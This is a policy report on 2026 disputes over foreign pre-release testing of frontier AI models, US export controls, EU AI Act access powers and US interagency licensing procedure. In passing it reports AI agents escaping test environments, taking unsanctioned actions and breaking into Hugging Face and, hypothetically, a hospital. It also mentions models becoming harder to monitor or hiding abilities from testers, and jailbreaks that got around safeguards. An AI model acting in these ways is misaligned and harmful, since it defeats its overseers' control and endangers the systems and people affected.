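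The government was more open after the June shutdown. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a few organisations to test both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A member of the Lords claimed that AISI had found ways around the safeguards, including ways to extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released Fable 5 anyway. The minister did not confirm those findings.

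On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only. The Financial Times reported that AISI had not received it, and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before a release. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a House of Commons committee that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

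Anthropic announced that the model was available only to a set of American organisations. It also said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad, according to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. So the government was involved in decisions about wider access, but this doesn't show that it told Anthropic to exclude AISI. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says the company gave no explanation. Around the same time, Anthropic gave the older Mythos 5 to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

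Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until American agencies had tested them. Its unnamed sources, a senior US official and another person familiar with the matter, said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. An unnamed British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

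AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra does not fit easily with a policy that covered every model. American agencies may have finished testing Astra in time for AISI to see it before release, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed the request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), in The Straits Times, carried a Reuters summary. Reuters had no immediate comment from Trump's representatives or the two companies. The next day, Narayan said on the record that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list the others, and ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, as The Indian Express points out.

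Access returned after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The Politico and Telegraph reports were also exactly 17 days apart, so the real interruption may have been longer or shorter. Narayan was cautious about how long the new arrangement would last, saying that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

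None of these accounts mentions a refused licence or an is-informed letter. The White House seems to have relied on a request, as it had with GPT-5.6 in June. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the same cyber office and the White House science office approached OpenAI that time. Companies had a reason to comply, because the government had shown that it could take a model offline. The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) questions how voluntary pre-release review in the US can be after the June order. But TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reports that a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily.

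AISI had no legal way to contest the request because it cannot compel companies to share their models. Where a regulator can demand access, as the European Union can, an American export order forbidding it would leave developers with conflicting legal obligations.

### What another tester adds and what it risks

Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. The figure, from a British government department's annual report, does not separate out those that the developers or American testers had already found. AISI also published findings about unsanctioned behaviour by Mythos 5 agents, but Anthropic had already disclosed that its agents had escaped test environments.

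Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 is better evidence that more testers find more flaws. Amazon's researchers found a technique that US government testers and AISI had apparently both missed. But Amazon is an American company, so the case doesn't show that some testers should be foreign.

Early access also helps a country defend itself. The minister told the Lords that AISI had worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies on the risks from the new models. In October, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Defenders have more time to prepare for such emergencies if they know what a model can do before its release.

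On the other side is the risk of a leak. An extra tester is worth having when:

chance of finding a serious flaw that others missed × harm prevented > chance of a leak × harm from the leak

As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that earlier testers missed a serious flaw, and AISI would catch three in ten such flaws in time for the developer to fix them. AISI then has a 3% chance of preventing the harm. If a leak would be as harmful as the flaw, AISI's access is worthwhile as long as the chance of a leak is below 3%. If AISI holds the weights and a leak would be ten times as harmful, the limit falls to 0.3%. If only a few answers could leak and would do a tenth of the harm, the limit rises to 30%. A government might therefore reasonably refuse to send weights abroad and still allow tests over a network.

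The risk also depends on how many others have the model. About 160 organisations were on the lists for Mythos Preview. If each had an independent 1% chance of leaking access, the chance of at least one leak would be 80.0%, and adding AISI would raise it only to 80.2%. The risk of a leak is therefore a weak reason to exclude a government testing body while many commercial partners have the same access. It is a stronger reason for an unreleased model that only a few people have used.

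A tester can also cause harm without leaking anything. In a headline listed with its report on Mythos 5.1, ITPro identified the testing firm Irregular as the source of misconfigurations behind security incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Test security therefore matters for American testers as well as foreign ones.

The official who spoke to Politico did not accuse AISI of leaking. The stated aim is to secure American systems first, which is a reason to give American agencies a head start but not to keep AISI out once that work is done.

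### Vetting staff

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes that American laboratories vet staff according to what they can access. Most employees would need only an immigration status check and a check against government lists. People who query unreleased models or run chemical, biological or cyber tests would face a closer review of their contacts with certain countries, including regular travel and financial ties. The few who can move raw model weights or turn off safeguards would face the strictest checks, adapted from government security clearance standards.

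Vetting would be part of a technology control plan, a written set of rules on who may see controlled technology. Universities and defence companies have used such plans for decades. An AI company would have to adapt its plan by recording employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a log of opened files would not include information that a model generates on demand.

The burden varies by nationality. If an employee still needs a licence, the company must apply for that person individually and keep them away from the controlled work while it waits. The EAR have exceptions for some technology and some partner countries, but no comparable one for Chinese nationals. The ITAR are stricter, with a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security concludes that laboratories may have to exclude these employees from certain weapons-related tests, though not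 from work on models in general.

California law is another obstacle to vetting. An employer that buys an investigative report on a worker must disclose what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the worker ask for a copy, which could alert someone the company suspects of spying. A presidential memorandum from June 2026 offers help with vetting, and Just Security suggests using it to have federal agencies do the sensitive checks and give companies only a recommendation. Just Security also suggests that Congress could override parts of the California law for a small number of roles. Either change would make it harder for a worker to discover and correct a mistake in the file.

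Vetting could help foreign testing bodies too. The ITAR already allow some transfers to an organisation's foreign employees who hold a clearance from the host government or pass a check of their contacts. British clearances could therefore reassure American officials about individual AISI testers, but AISI itself would still need permission to receive the data.

### An exception for named testing bodies

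BIS could write a licence exception that lets developers share models and test results with listed bodies such as AISI. The abandoned Diffusion Rule set a precedent with its exception for sending chips and model weights to 18 allies and partners, as King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains. An exception for testing bodies could have a much shorter list and require secure facilities, vetted staff and records of every test.

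Such an exception would save developers from classifying thousands of answers one by one, and it would be useful beyond AISI. Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised it trusted access to their models, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*. The lab's researchers will ask about subjects that are more likely to involve controlled information.

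Even with the exception, BIS could not waive the State Department's ITAR rules, and it could still require an individual licence through an is-informed letter, as it did in June. The White House could also make another informal request. Independent researchers would probably benefit less, because BIS would find it much easier to approve an allied government's institute than a small foreign laboratory.

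### Testing in the United States

Foreign testers could travel to the developer instead of receiving a model abroad. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that AISI announced plans for an office there in 2024, although export law was not the stated purpose. Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies could also let foreign testers work on site.

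Testing on the developer's premises protects the weights, since no copy has to leave the building. It doesn't remove the licensing problem, because showing controlled information to a British tester in San Francisco is a deemed export to Britain. AISI could send American citizens or permanent residents, but reporting controlled details to London would raise the same problem. AISI would also have to pay for staff in an expensive city and might depend on the developer's equipment.

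### Sharing results without access

American testers could run the tests and send AISI the results. Britain and Canada already plan something similar with each other. Under the agreement described in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, they plan to share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests.

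A summary with scores and general warnings would rarely contain controlled technology. But AISI could not check the method or follow up a strange answer with its own questions, and it would be relying on the tests it was meant to supplement. Full transcripts would solve some of these problems, but sending them could be an export. Shared tools would at least make results easier to interpret. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software, to become the industry standard, and note that evaluators in the United States already use it.

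### A time limit on American review

A time limit would let American agencies go first without allowing them to delay AISI indefinitely. If American testers had a model to themselves for the first 10 days of the voluntary 30-day review, AISI would still have 20 days to test it before release. AISI and CAISI took about a week to publish their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, so 20 days would be enough for a first look, though not for a long biological study.

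CAISI already has agreements with developers to test models before release, as Axios reported in May in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A deadline could go into these agreements or into the White House's review framework, which the administration has kept confidential. In September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations asked Trump to publish the framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly objects that a few people are deciding who gets access on terms nobody else can see. Publishing the framework would not set a deadline, but AISI would know whether one existed.

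American agencies might not have repaired their own systems by the deadline. If they found a specific flaw, they could ask for more time, but the extension would be short and fixed so that the exception did not become routine. The delay would also apply to only some models, because the White House plans to review closed models and leave out open ones, according to unnamed sources in GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. AISI could therefore test an open Chinese model on the day it came out while still waiting for a closed American one.

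## Disclosure laws and the limits on sending technical information abroad

AISI relies on developers to offer it models, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model and documents about it, and to fine a developer that refuses. If the United States forbade a transfer that the Commission demanded, the developer would have to break one law or the other. No such case was publicly known by early December 2026, although the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ended only 33 days before the Commission's powers began.

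### What developers must hand over

Much of the information that the EU AI Act requires companies to disclose never becomes public. Margoni and King (2026) explain in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* that the Act directs sensitive information to narrower audiences. Under Article 53, authorities can see the technical documentation, companies that build on a model get the information they need to do so, and the public gets a summary of the training content.

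The technical documentation is the part most likely to interest an export official. Under Annex XI of the Act, it must describe the model's architecture, number of parameters, training methods, data and computation used. Developers of models with systemic risk must add their evaluation results, and Article 55 requires them to report serious incidents.

In the European Commission's published text, Article 91 lets the Commission demand this documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance. The AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can then request source code or access through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software query the model over a network.

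Under Article 2 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can include model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access the developer's own employees have. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

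The American state laws ask for less technical detail, and most of it either goes on a public website or stays in the country.

| Provision | What the developer provides | Who receives it | Possible export problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI | Technical documentation | AI Office, on request | Controlled technical details in the documents |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident reports | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A description of a working attack |
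| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Access to the model | The Commission or its experts | The weights, the answers, or use of the model |
| California Business and Professions Code, section 22757.12 | Risk framework and a report with each new model | The public | Very little |
| The same code, sections 22757.12(d) and 22757.13 | Summaries of risks from internal use; critical incident reports, normally within 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services | Only if a foreign national reads controlled details |
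| New York General Business Law, Article 44-B | Risk framework; incident reports within 72 hours | The public; state officials | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits | The auditor | Foreign nationals on the audit team |

The Illinois approach carries more export risk than California's, which requires no audit, because an auditor needs to see more than the public does. But an auditing firm can usually avoid this risk by choosing which employees see the sensitive files.

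Even the European documents would rarely need an American licence at present. BIS has had no entry for model weights on its control list since November, and technical information outside the list can generally go to Europe without a licence. A document would most likely need one because it contained something that is on the list, such as details of a chemical weapon, or because BIS had sent the developer a letter requiring one.

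### Publication, redaction and confidentiality

American export controls do not cover most published information. Under section 734.7 of the EAR, unclassified technology counts as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further, for instance on an open website. Section 734.3(b)(3) excludes published technology from the regulations. A developer can therefore post the risk framework that California requires without asking BIS for permission, even though people in China can read it.

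A letter like the one in June would not normally change this. The military-intelligence provision behind that letter covers items subject to the EAR, as Mayer Brown explains, and published technology is not subject to the EAR. The exclusion also lets the Commission test an American model with published weights without raising the question of whether the weights need a licence.

The exclusion for published information has exceptions. Some encryption software stays under the EAR after publication, and the State Department has long maintained that companies need its approval before they publish technical data about weapons. The exclusion also doesn't cover anything a developer keeps secret. When a company sends documents to the Commission in confidence, they are protected from competitors, but they remain unpublished, so BIS's export controls still apply.

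California addresses the remaining risk by allowing redaction. Section 22757.12(f) lets a developer remove material from its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. New York also allows redactions. These publication duties are therefore unlikely to conflict with export law, but a developer could falsely cite national security to hide an embarrassing test result. The public could not tell whether a redaction was justified, although investigators could ask for the original.

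EU law has no comparable right to redact a document that the Commission has requested, and relies instead on confidentiality after delivery. Article 78, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*, requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, and public and national security interests. These protections might persuade BIS to grant a licence, but a licence is still needed because the export takes place when the document reaches Brussels.

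Incident reporting deadlines could conflict with export controls. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm, and a developer could hardly get an export licence in two days. The BIS control-list entry for technology related to hacking tools, 4E001, exempts information exchanged to respond to a cyber incident or disclose a vulnerability when the recipient is responsible for carrying out or coordinating the repair. This exemption fits a report to a national cybersecurity agency better than one to the AI Office, whose job is to supervise the developer.

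### Evaluation without sending the weights

The Commission can avoid the hardest export question by querying a model over a network while the weights stay in the United States. Under BIS's older advice on remote software, an official in Brussels could do this without a licence unless the answers contained controlled information.

But the June letter departed from that advice, so a developer that receives its own letter cannot rely on the advice. The Commission may also decide that queries are not enough. For example, its experts might want to examine a model's internal calculations as it answers, to find out whether it can hide its abilities from testers.

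Logs are a less obvious source of conflict. Article 2(3) of the European Commission regulation lets the Commission require a developer to switch off logging that could track the evaluation, but only as far as needed to protect the evaluation. A developer worried about export law would instead want a complete record of what the model told each foreign tester, and the EAR require exporters to keep records of their transactions for five years. A sealed log that the developer could open only for an export investigation might satisfy both sides, but neither has proposed one publicly.

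Article 3 of the regulation requires the Commission's outside experts to be independent and to protect sensitive information, but sets no condition on their nationality. If a Chinese citizen working for the Commission in Brussels read controlled technology, that could count as a further export to China under the EAR. The Commission could avoid this by assigning someone else, provided the developer knew about the problem and raised it early.

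### A hypothetical case of contradictory orders

In a hypothetical case, an American developer earns €20 billion a year worldwide, including €3 billion in the EU. In March 2027, BIS sends it a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national uses its newest model, with an exemption for 40 European banks and utilities. In April, agents running on the model break into a Dutch hospital's computers. The Commission orders the developer to provide API access and a copy of the weights within 30 days so that it can evaluate the model.

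The exemption matters because the AI Act covers models that developers place on the EU market. If BIS had cut off every European customer, the developer could argue that the model was no longer on that market and that the Commission had no power to evaluate it. The contradiction is therefore sharpest when a letter leaves some Europeans with access, or when the Commission is investigating something that happened while they still had it. Partial restrictions have also become more practical. After the June order, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, according to a law-firm commentary on Mondaq.

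The developer's safest first step is to apply for a licence. Waiting for BIS to decide would break no American law, and Article 13 of the regulation lets the developer request more time from the Commission if it asks before the deadline. The Commission would consider whether a delay might harm the investigation. BIS's decision would depend on politics as well as on the merits. When the British government asked the White House for an exemption in June, the answer was that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Even if BIS refused, the application would be evidence that the developer had tried to get permission, which could reduce a fine because Article 101 of the AI Act requires fines to be proportionate.

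The developer could also offer limited access. API queries from Brussels would still require a licence, because the letter covers use of the model. But Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts, and nothing in its rules for selecting them excludes an American working in the United States. That person could test the model without a licence and send Brussels a report of scores and general findings. If the Commission found this inadequate, the developer would still be in breach, because Article 2(2) forbids technical or other constraints that materially impede an evaluation.

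If half the developer's European revenue depends on the model, withdrawing it from Europe would cost €125 million a month in sales. After about five months, the lost sales would exceed the maximum fine of €600 million, which is 3% of €20 billion. Withdrawal might end the developer's future duties for this model, but the Commission could still fine it for having refused access earlier. Under Article 10 of the regulation, the Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose the fine, and further investigative steps restart that period.

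If the developer refused, the Commission could fine it, but only after sending preliminary findings and allowing at least 21 days for a reply. The developer could then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. Meanwhile, under *Article 93*, the Commission could order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. In an urgent case, it could keep the model off the market even before opening formal proceedings if there were initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

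The developer could also obey the Commission and ignore BIS, but the risk of criminal charges and an export ban makes this choice far worse, even though it might look cheaper on fines alone. Free access for a regulator may have little commercial value, so the maximum civil fine under ECRA could be as low as $300,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation. BIS could count several violations, but it would need about 2,000 at that rate to reach $600 million.

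A well-advised developer would probably apply for the licence, ask for an extension and propose an American expert, all in the first week. If neither government compromised, it would most likely obey BIS and accept the European fine, because violating US export controls could send its managers to prison. European law would then have less force against American developers than its text suggests, even if the Commission collected the full fine.

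### What has happened so far

Before August 2026, the Commission depended on companies to volunteer access. In May, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but Anthropic had not given it access to Mythos after four or five meetings, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that once its new powers began, it would "ensure to receive, if needed" access to Mythos, IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported.

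Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access in late May, but the June order interrupted the talks. The Commission replied that such measures must not discriminate against partners, according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*, and it opened discussions with the White House. The Next Web listed ENISA among the organisations that had lost access. But on 1 July the Commission, which was in a better position to know, said that Anthropic's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", as quoted in MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA had apparently lost only the prospect of access, and Anthropic had broken no European order by withholding it, because no EU authority could yet issue one.

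On 10 September the Commission announced that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026, from Bloomberg) describes months of wrangling over the type and scope of access, and says the American restrictions made access harder to arrange. The export controls had ended ten weeks before the announcement, so they cannot explain the whole delay, although foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained uncertain after they ended. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. Regnier credited "constructive engagement" for the access to Mythos 5 and did not mention Article 92.

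The Commission first used its formal powers in late August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August. One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

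Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in Lisbon in November that the companies had answered the requests on safety, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions because it lacked a full picture of recent incidents, some of which it had learned about from the press. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

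Most of that information would need no export licence. A detailed account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face might be an exception, but neither company is known to have withheld anything on export grounds. Disclosure laws and export controls could contradict each other, but there is no public record of the Commission ordering access to a model under Article 92, of BIS refusing a licence for a disclosure to the Commission, or of a fine for failing to provide access. A dispute could have gone unnoticed, however, because both governments normally keep such files confidential.

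The risk will grow if the Commission moves from asking developers questions to evaluating their models. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders that urged the Commission in November to do so, and to fine developers and remove models from the market where necessary. The Commission may lack the staff to evaluate many models, since 40 people in its AI Office work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. But it is building its own secure test environments for the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Once those are ready, the Commission will have somewhere to keep a copy of an American model's weights, and developers will find it harder to argue that remote queries are the only safe option.

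## How the US executive branch settles disputes between agencies

When a developer asks BIS for a licence to show controlled information to the European Commission, the Departments of State, Defense and Energy can each object. A disagreement can go through three committees to the president. The procedure has written deadlines and voting rules, but it covers only licence applications, and the biggest American disputes over AI exports in 2026 were about whether to impose a control at all.

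### From an application to the president

President Clinton created the procedure in December 1995 with Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (1995). The same steps appear in part 750 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*. The government must decide an application or send it to the president within 90 calendar days of registering it.

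Suppose Nvidia applies to sell H200s to a Chinese cloud company and the Defense Department wants the application denied. BIS has nine days to check the application and pass it to the other departments, which then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite both a statute and a regulation. If it misses the deadline or leaves out the citations, BIS treats it as having no objection.

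If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee. Its chair, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints, decides without a vote after considering the members' recommendations and anything the applicant tells the committee in person. If the chair approves Nvidia's sale, the Defense Department can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where assistant secretaries vote. The next appeal goes to the Export Administration Review Board, whose members are the cabinet secretaries. If the Secretary of Defense loses there too, he can write to the president.

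| Step | Who takes part | Who decides | Time allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check | BIS | BIS | 9 days | 9 |
| Department review | State, Defense, Energy | Nobody yet; each makes a recommendation | 30 days | 39 |
| Operating Committee | Officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy | The chair | 14 days | 53 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries from the same four departments | Majority vote | 5 days to appeal, then 11 | 69 |
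| Export Administration Review Board | The four secretaries | Majority vote | 5 days to appeal, then 11 | 85 |
| President | The president | The president | 5 days to appeal; no limit on deciding | 90 |

Commerce therefore has more power than the other agencies in the Operating Committee, but only one of four votes in each of the two bodies above it. Representatives of the military's Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Central Intelligence Agency attend meetings of all three bodies but cannot vote.

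The 1995 order also gave a vote to a fifth agency, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which became part of the State Department in 1999. Votes can now tie two to two, and part 750 has no rule for a tie. BIS does have a rule for deadlocks over the Entity List, its list of restricted organisations. If a committee cannot reach a majority by the deadline, the matter goes up a level, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations.

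The version of part 750 in force in March 2026 still had the steps and deadlines of 1995, but the deadlines have been a poor guide to how long reviews take. Reuters' *US business lobby urges Trump to end new curbs on exports* (2025) reported that thousands of applications were stalled in August 2025 because of turmoil and near paralysis at BIS. Nvidia said the review and licensing of its H200 sales took more than half a year.

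Some reviews can last more than 90 days without breaking the limit, because the clock stops while officials check a buyer, seek assurances from another government or wait for an applicant who has agreed to a delay. But an applicant has little recourse if officials miss the deadline, because the 1995 order states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

### Who has no vote

Neither the order nor part 750 gives a committee seat to a body responsible for AI safety. CAISI is part of Commerce, so its findings reach the committees only if Commerce presents them. The NSA can present its views through the Defense Department, its parent agency. Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security, and the White House cyber office that asked companies to withhold models from AISI have no vote.

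The committees can invite other departments to take part. The head of any interested department can also require the Secretary of Commerce to put a licensing matter before the Review Board. Treasury can use this to force a discussion, but it does not help CAISI, whose director ultimately answers to the Secretary of Commerce.

When Clinton moved some encryption products from the State Department's export controls to Commerce's in 1996, he gave the Justice Department a vote on them in the upper two bodies and full membership of the Operating Committee. IP Mall, a legal archive, reproduces the text. A president could similarly add a seat for AI models without asking Congress. A fifth member would make ties less likely, though if that member were CAISI, Commerce would in effect have two of the five votes.

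Giving a safety body a vote would be a smaller change than giving it a veto. In 2021 a member of the House of Representatives proposed an amendment that would have let any one agency's view dominate licensing. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims warned in *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee* that this could politicise decisions. The same objection would apply to a safety body that could block a licence by itself, but not to one that had to persuade two or three other departments.

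### Decisions that bypass the committees

BIS can change the outcome of thousands of future applications by writing a general rule, which the licensing committees do not vote on. One example is the January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China.

An is-informed letter also starts outside the committees, which become involved only if the recipient applies for a licence and the departments disagree. After the June letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic negotiated with officials instead of applying, and the heads of several agencies approved its changes one by one. This resembled the formal procedure, but no published rule specified which agencies had to agree or what would happen if one refused.

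The informal route was faster, with the controls ending on 30 June. If Anthropic had applied for a licence on 13 June and the departments had used all 90 days, the application would have reached the president on 11 September. A company might well prefer the informal route, even without a deadline to rely on when talks begin.

The president can also settle an export question himself, sometimes as part of a deal that covers other issues. In September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed company. China objected, and after Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, the United States suspended the rule for a year from 10 November. In exchange, China suspended new export controls on rare earths, metals used in many electronic products, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025).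 The licensing committees could not have made that deal because they have no authority over Chinese minerals.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed an order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he had planned to sign a stronger version on 21 May but rejected it a few hours before the signing, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns.

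The order put Treasury, the NSA and Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of testing. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that they had 60 days to develop classified tests of models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", so the threshold depends on what a model can do rather than the computation used to train it. The NSA runs the tests, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

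The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing a model. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider allowing for up to 30 days of government access in their release schedules, and said the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. But Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out that the order disclaims any authority to require licences, permits or advance clearance for developing or distributing models.

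Commerce then required a licence for two models. Lawyers can reconcile the order with the June letter, because the order limits what agencies may do under the order, while the letter relied on separate powers in ECRA and the EAR. The two are hard to reconcile as policy, because the administration had rejected compulsory licensing as a way of dealing with dangerous cyber capabilities, then used it less than two weeks later because of a model's cyber capabilities.

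The letter also came before the new system could help. The agencies had until 1 August to finish their tests and threshold, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), so on 12 June they still had 50 days left. Even a finished framework might not have been enough, because it concerns models before release and Fable 5 had already been on sale for three days.

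It is unclear how much the three agencies had built by August. A review framework existed by September, but the administration had not published it by early December, so outsiders do not know where the threshold lies, which models have crossed it, or whether the agencies met their deadline. In September the White House asked companies to let American agencies test new models before AISI did, which suggests that some form of review was under way.

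### The dispute behind the remote-access rule

When BIS announced the November rule on renting chips abroad, it stated that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy. WilmerHale took the wording as a sign that the agencies had been divided over whether to issue the rule. Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce official, called it unprecedented for BIS to distance itself from its own rule in this way, according to *US restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips*, a UA.News summary of a South China Morning Post report.

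The 132-page rule still went out in the name of Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS. Treasury and the National Security Council could write the text, but they needed Commerce to issue it because ECRA gives the Secretary of Commerce the power to issue export rules.

No official has publicly admitted opposing the rule. The best evidence about who did comes from a closely related dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. American officials suspected Megaspeed of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, which the company denies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 13 November that Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months. "Commerce has the pen," he said, as quoted in the Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports*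 (2026).

*Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) gives a more detailed account based on six unnamed sources. On 5 November, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick met in the White House Situation Room with the defense secretary, the trade representative and Marco Rubio, who was secretary of state and national security adviser. The others wanted export controls on companies suspected of diverting chips. Lutnick said he needed to check with the president, so the group went to the Oval Office that afternoon.

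Lutnick warned Trump that the controls would start a trade war with China. The others replied that China was already doing what he feared. Trump called Elon Musk, who supported the controls, and then told the group to go ahead. According to the sources, Trump had also approved action in May and August, but Commerce had not carried it out. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the other claims.

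The remote-access rule appeared about ten days later. Caputo and Curi do not mention it, so its link to the Oval Office meeting is an inference, though a plausible one because the same departments were involved and BIS publicly credited the rule to Treasury. The National Law Review called the rule long-awaited, which suggests officials were working on it well before 5 November. Most likely, Commerce's leaders had resisted a rule that others had prepared, and lost once Trump sided against them. The scandal over Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed, which featured in the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, must have added to the pressure.

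Commerce had some reason for caution about Megaspeed, since listing a suspect can complicate an investigation. In a joint statement with the Justice Department, it said it had opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. BIS agents also inspected the company before the Justice Department took over the criminal case. But Trump gave a different explanation on 16 November, saying that Lutnick may have held off to avoid angering China.

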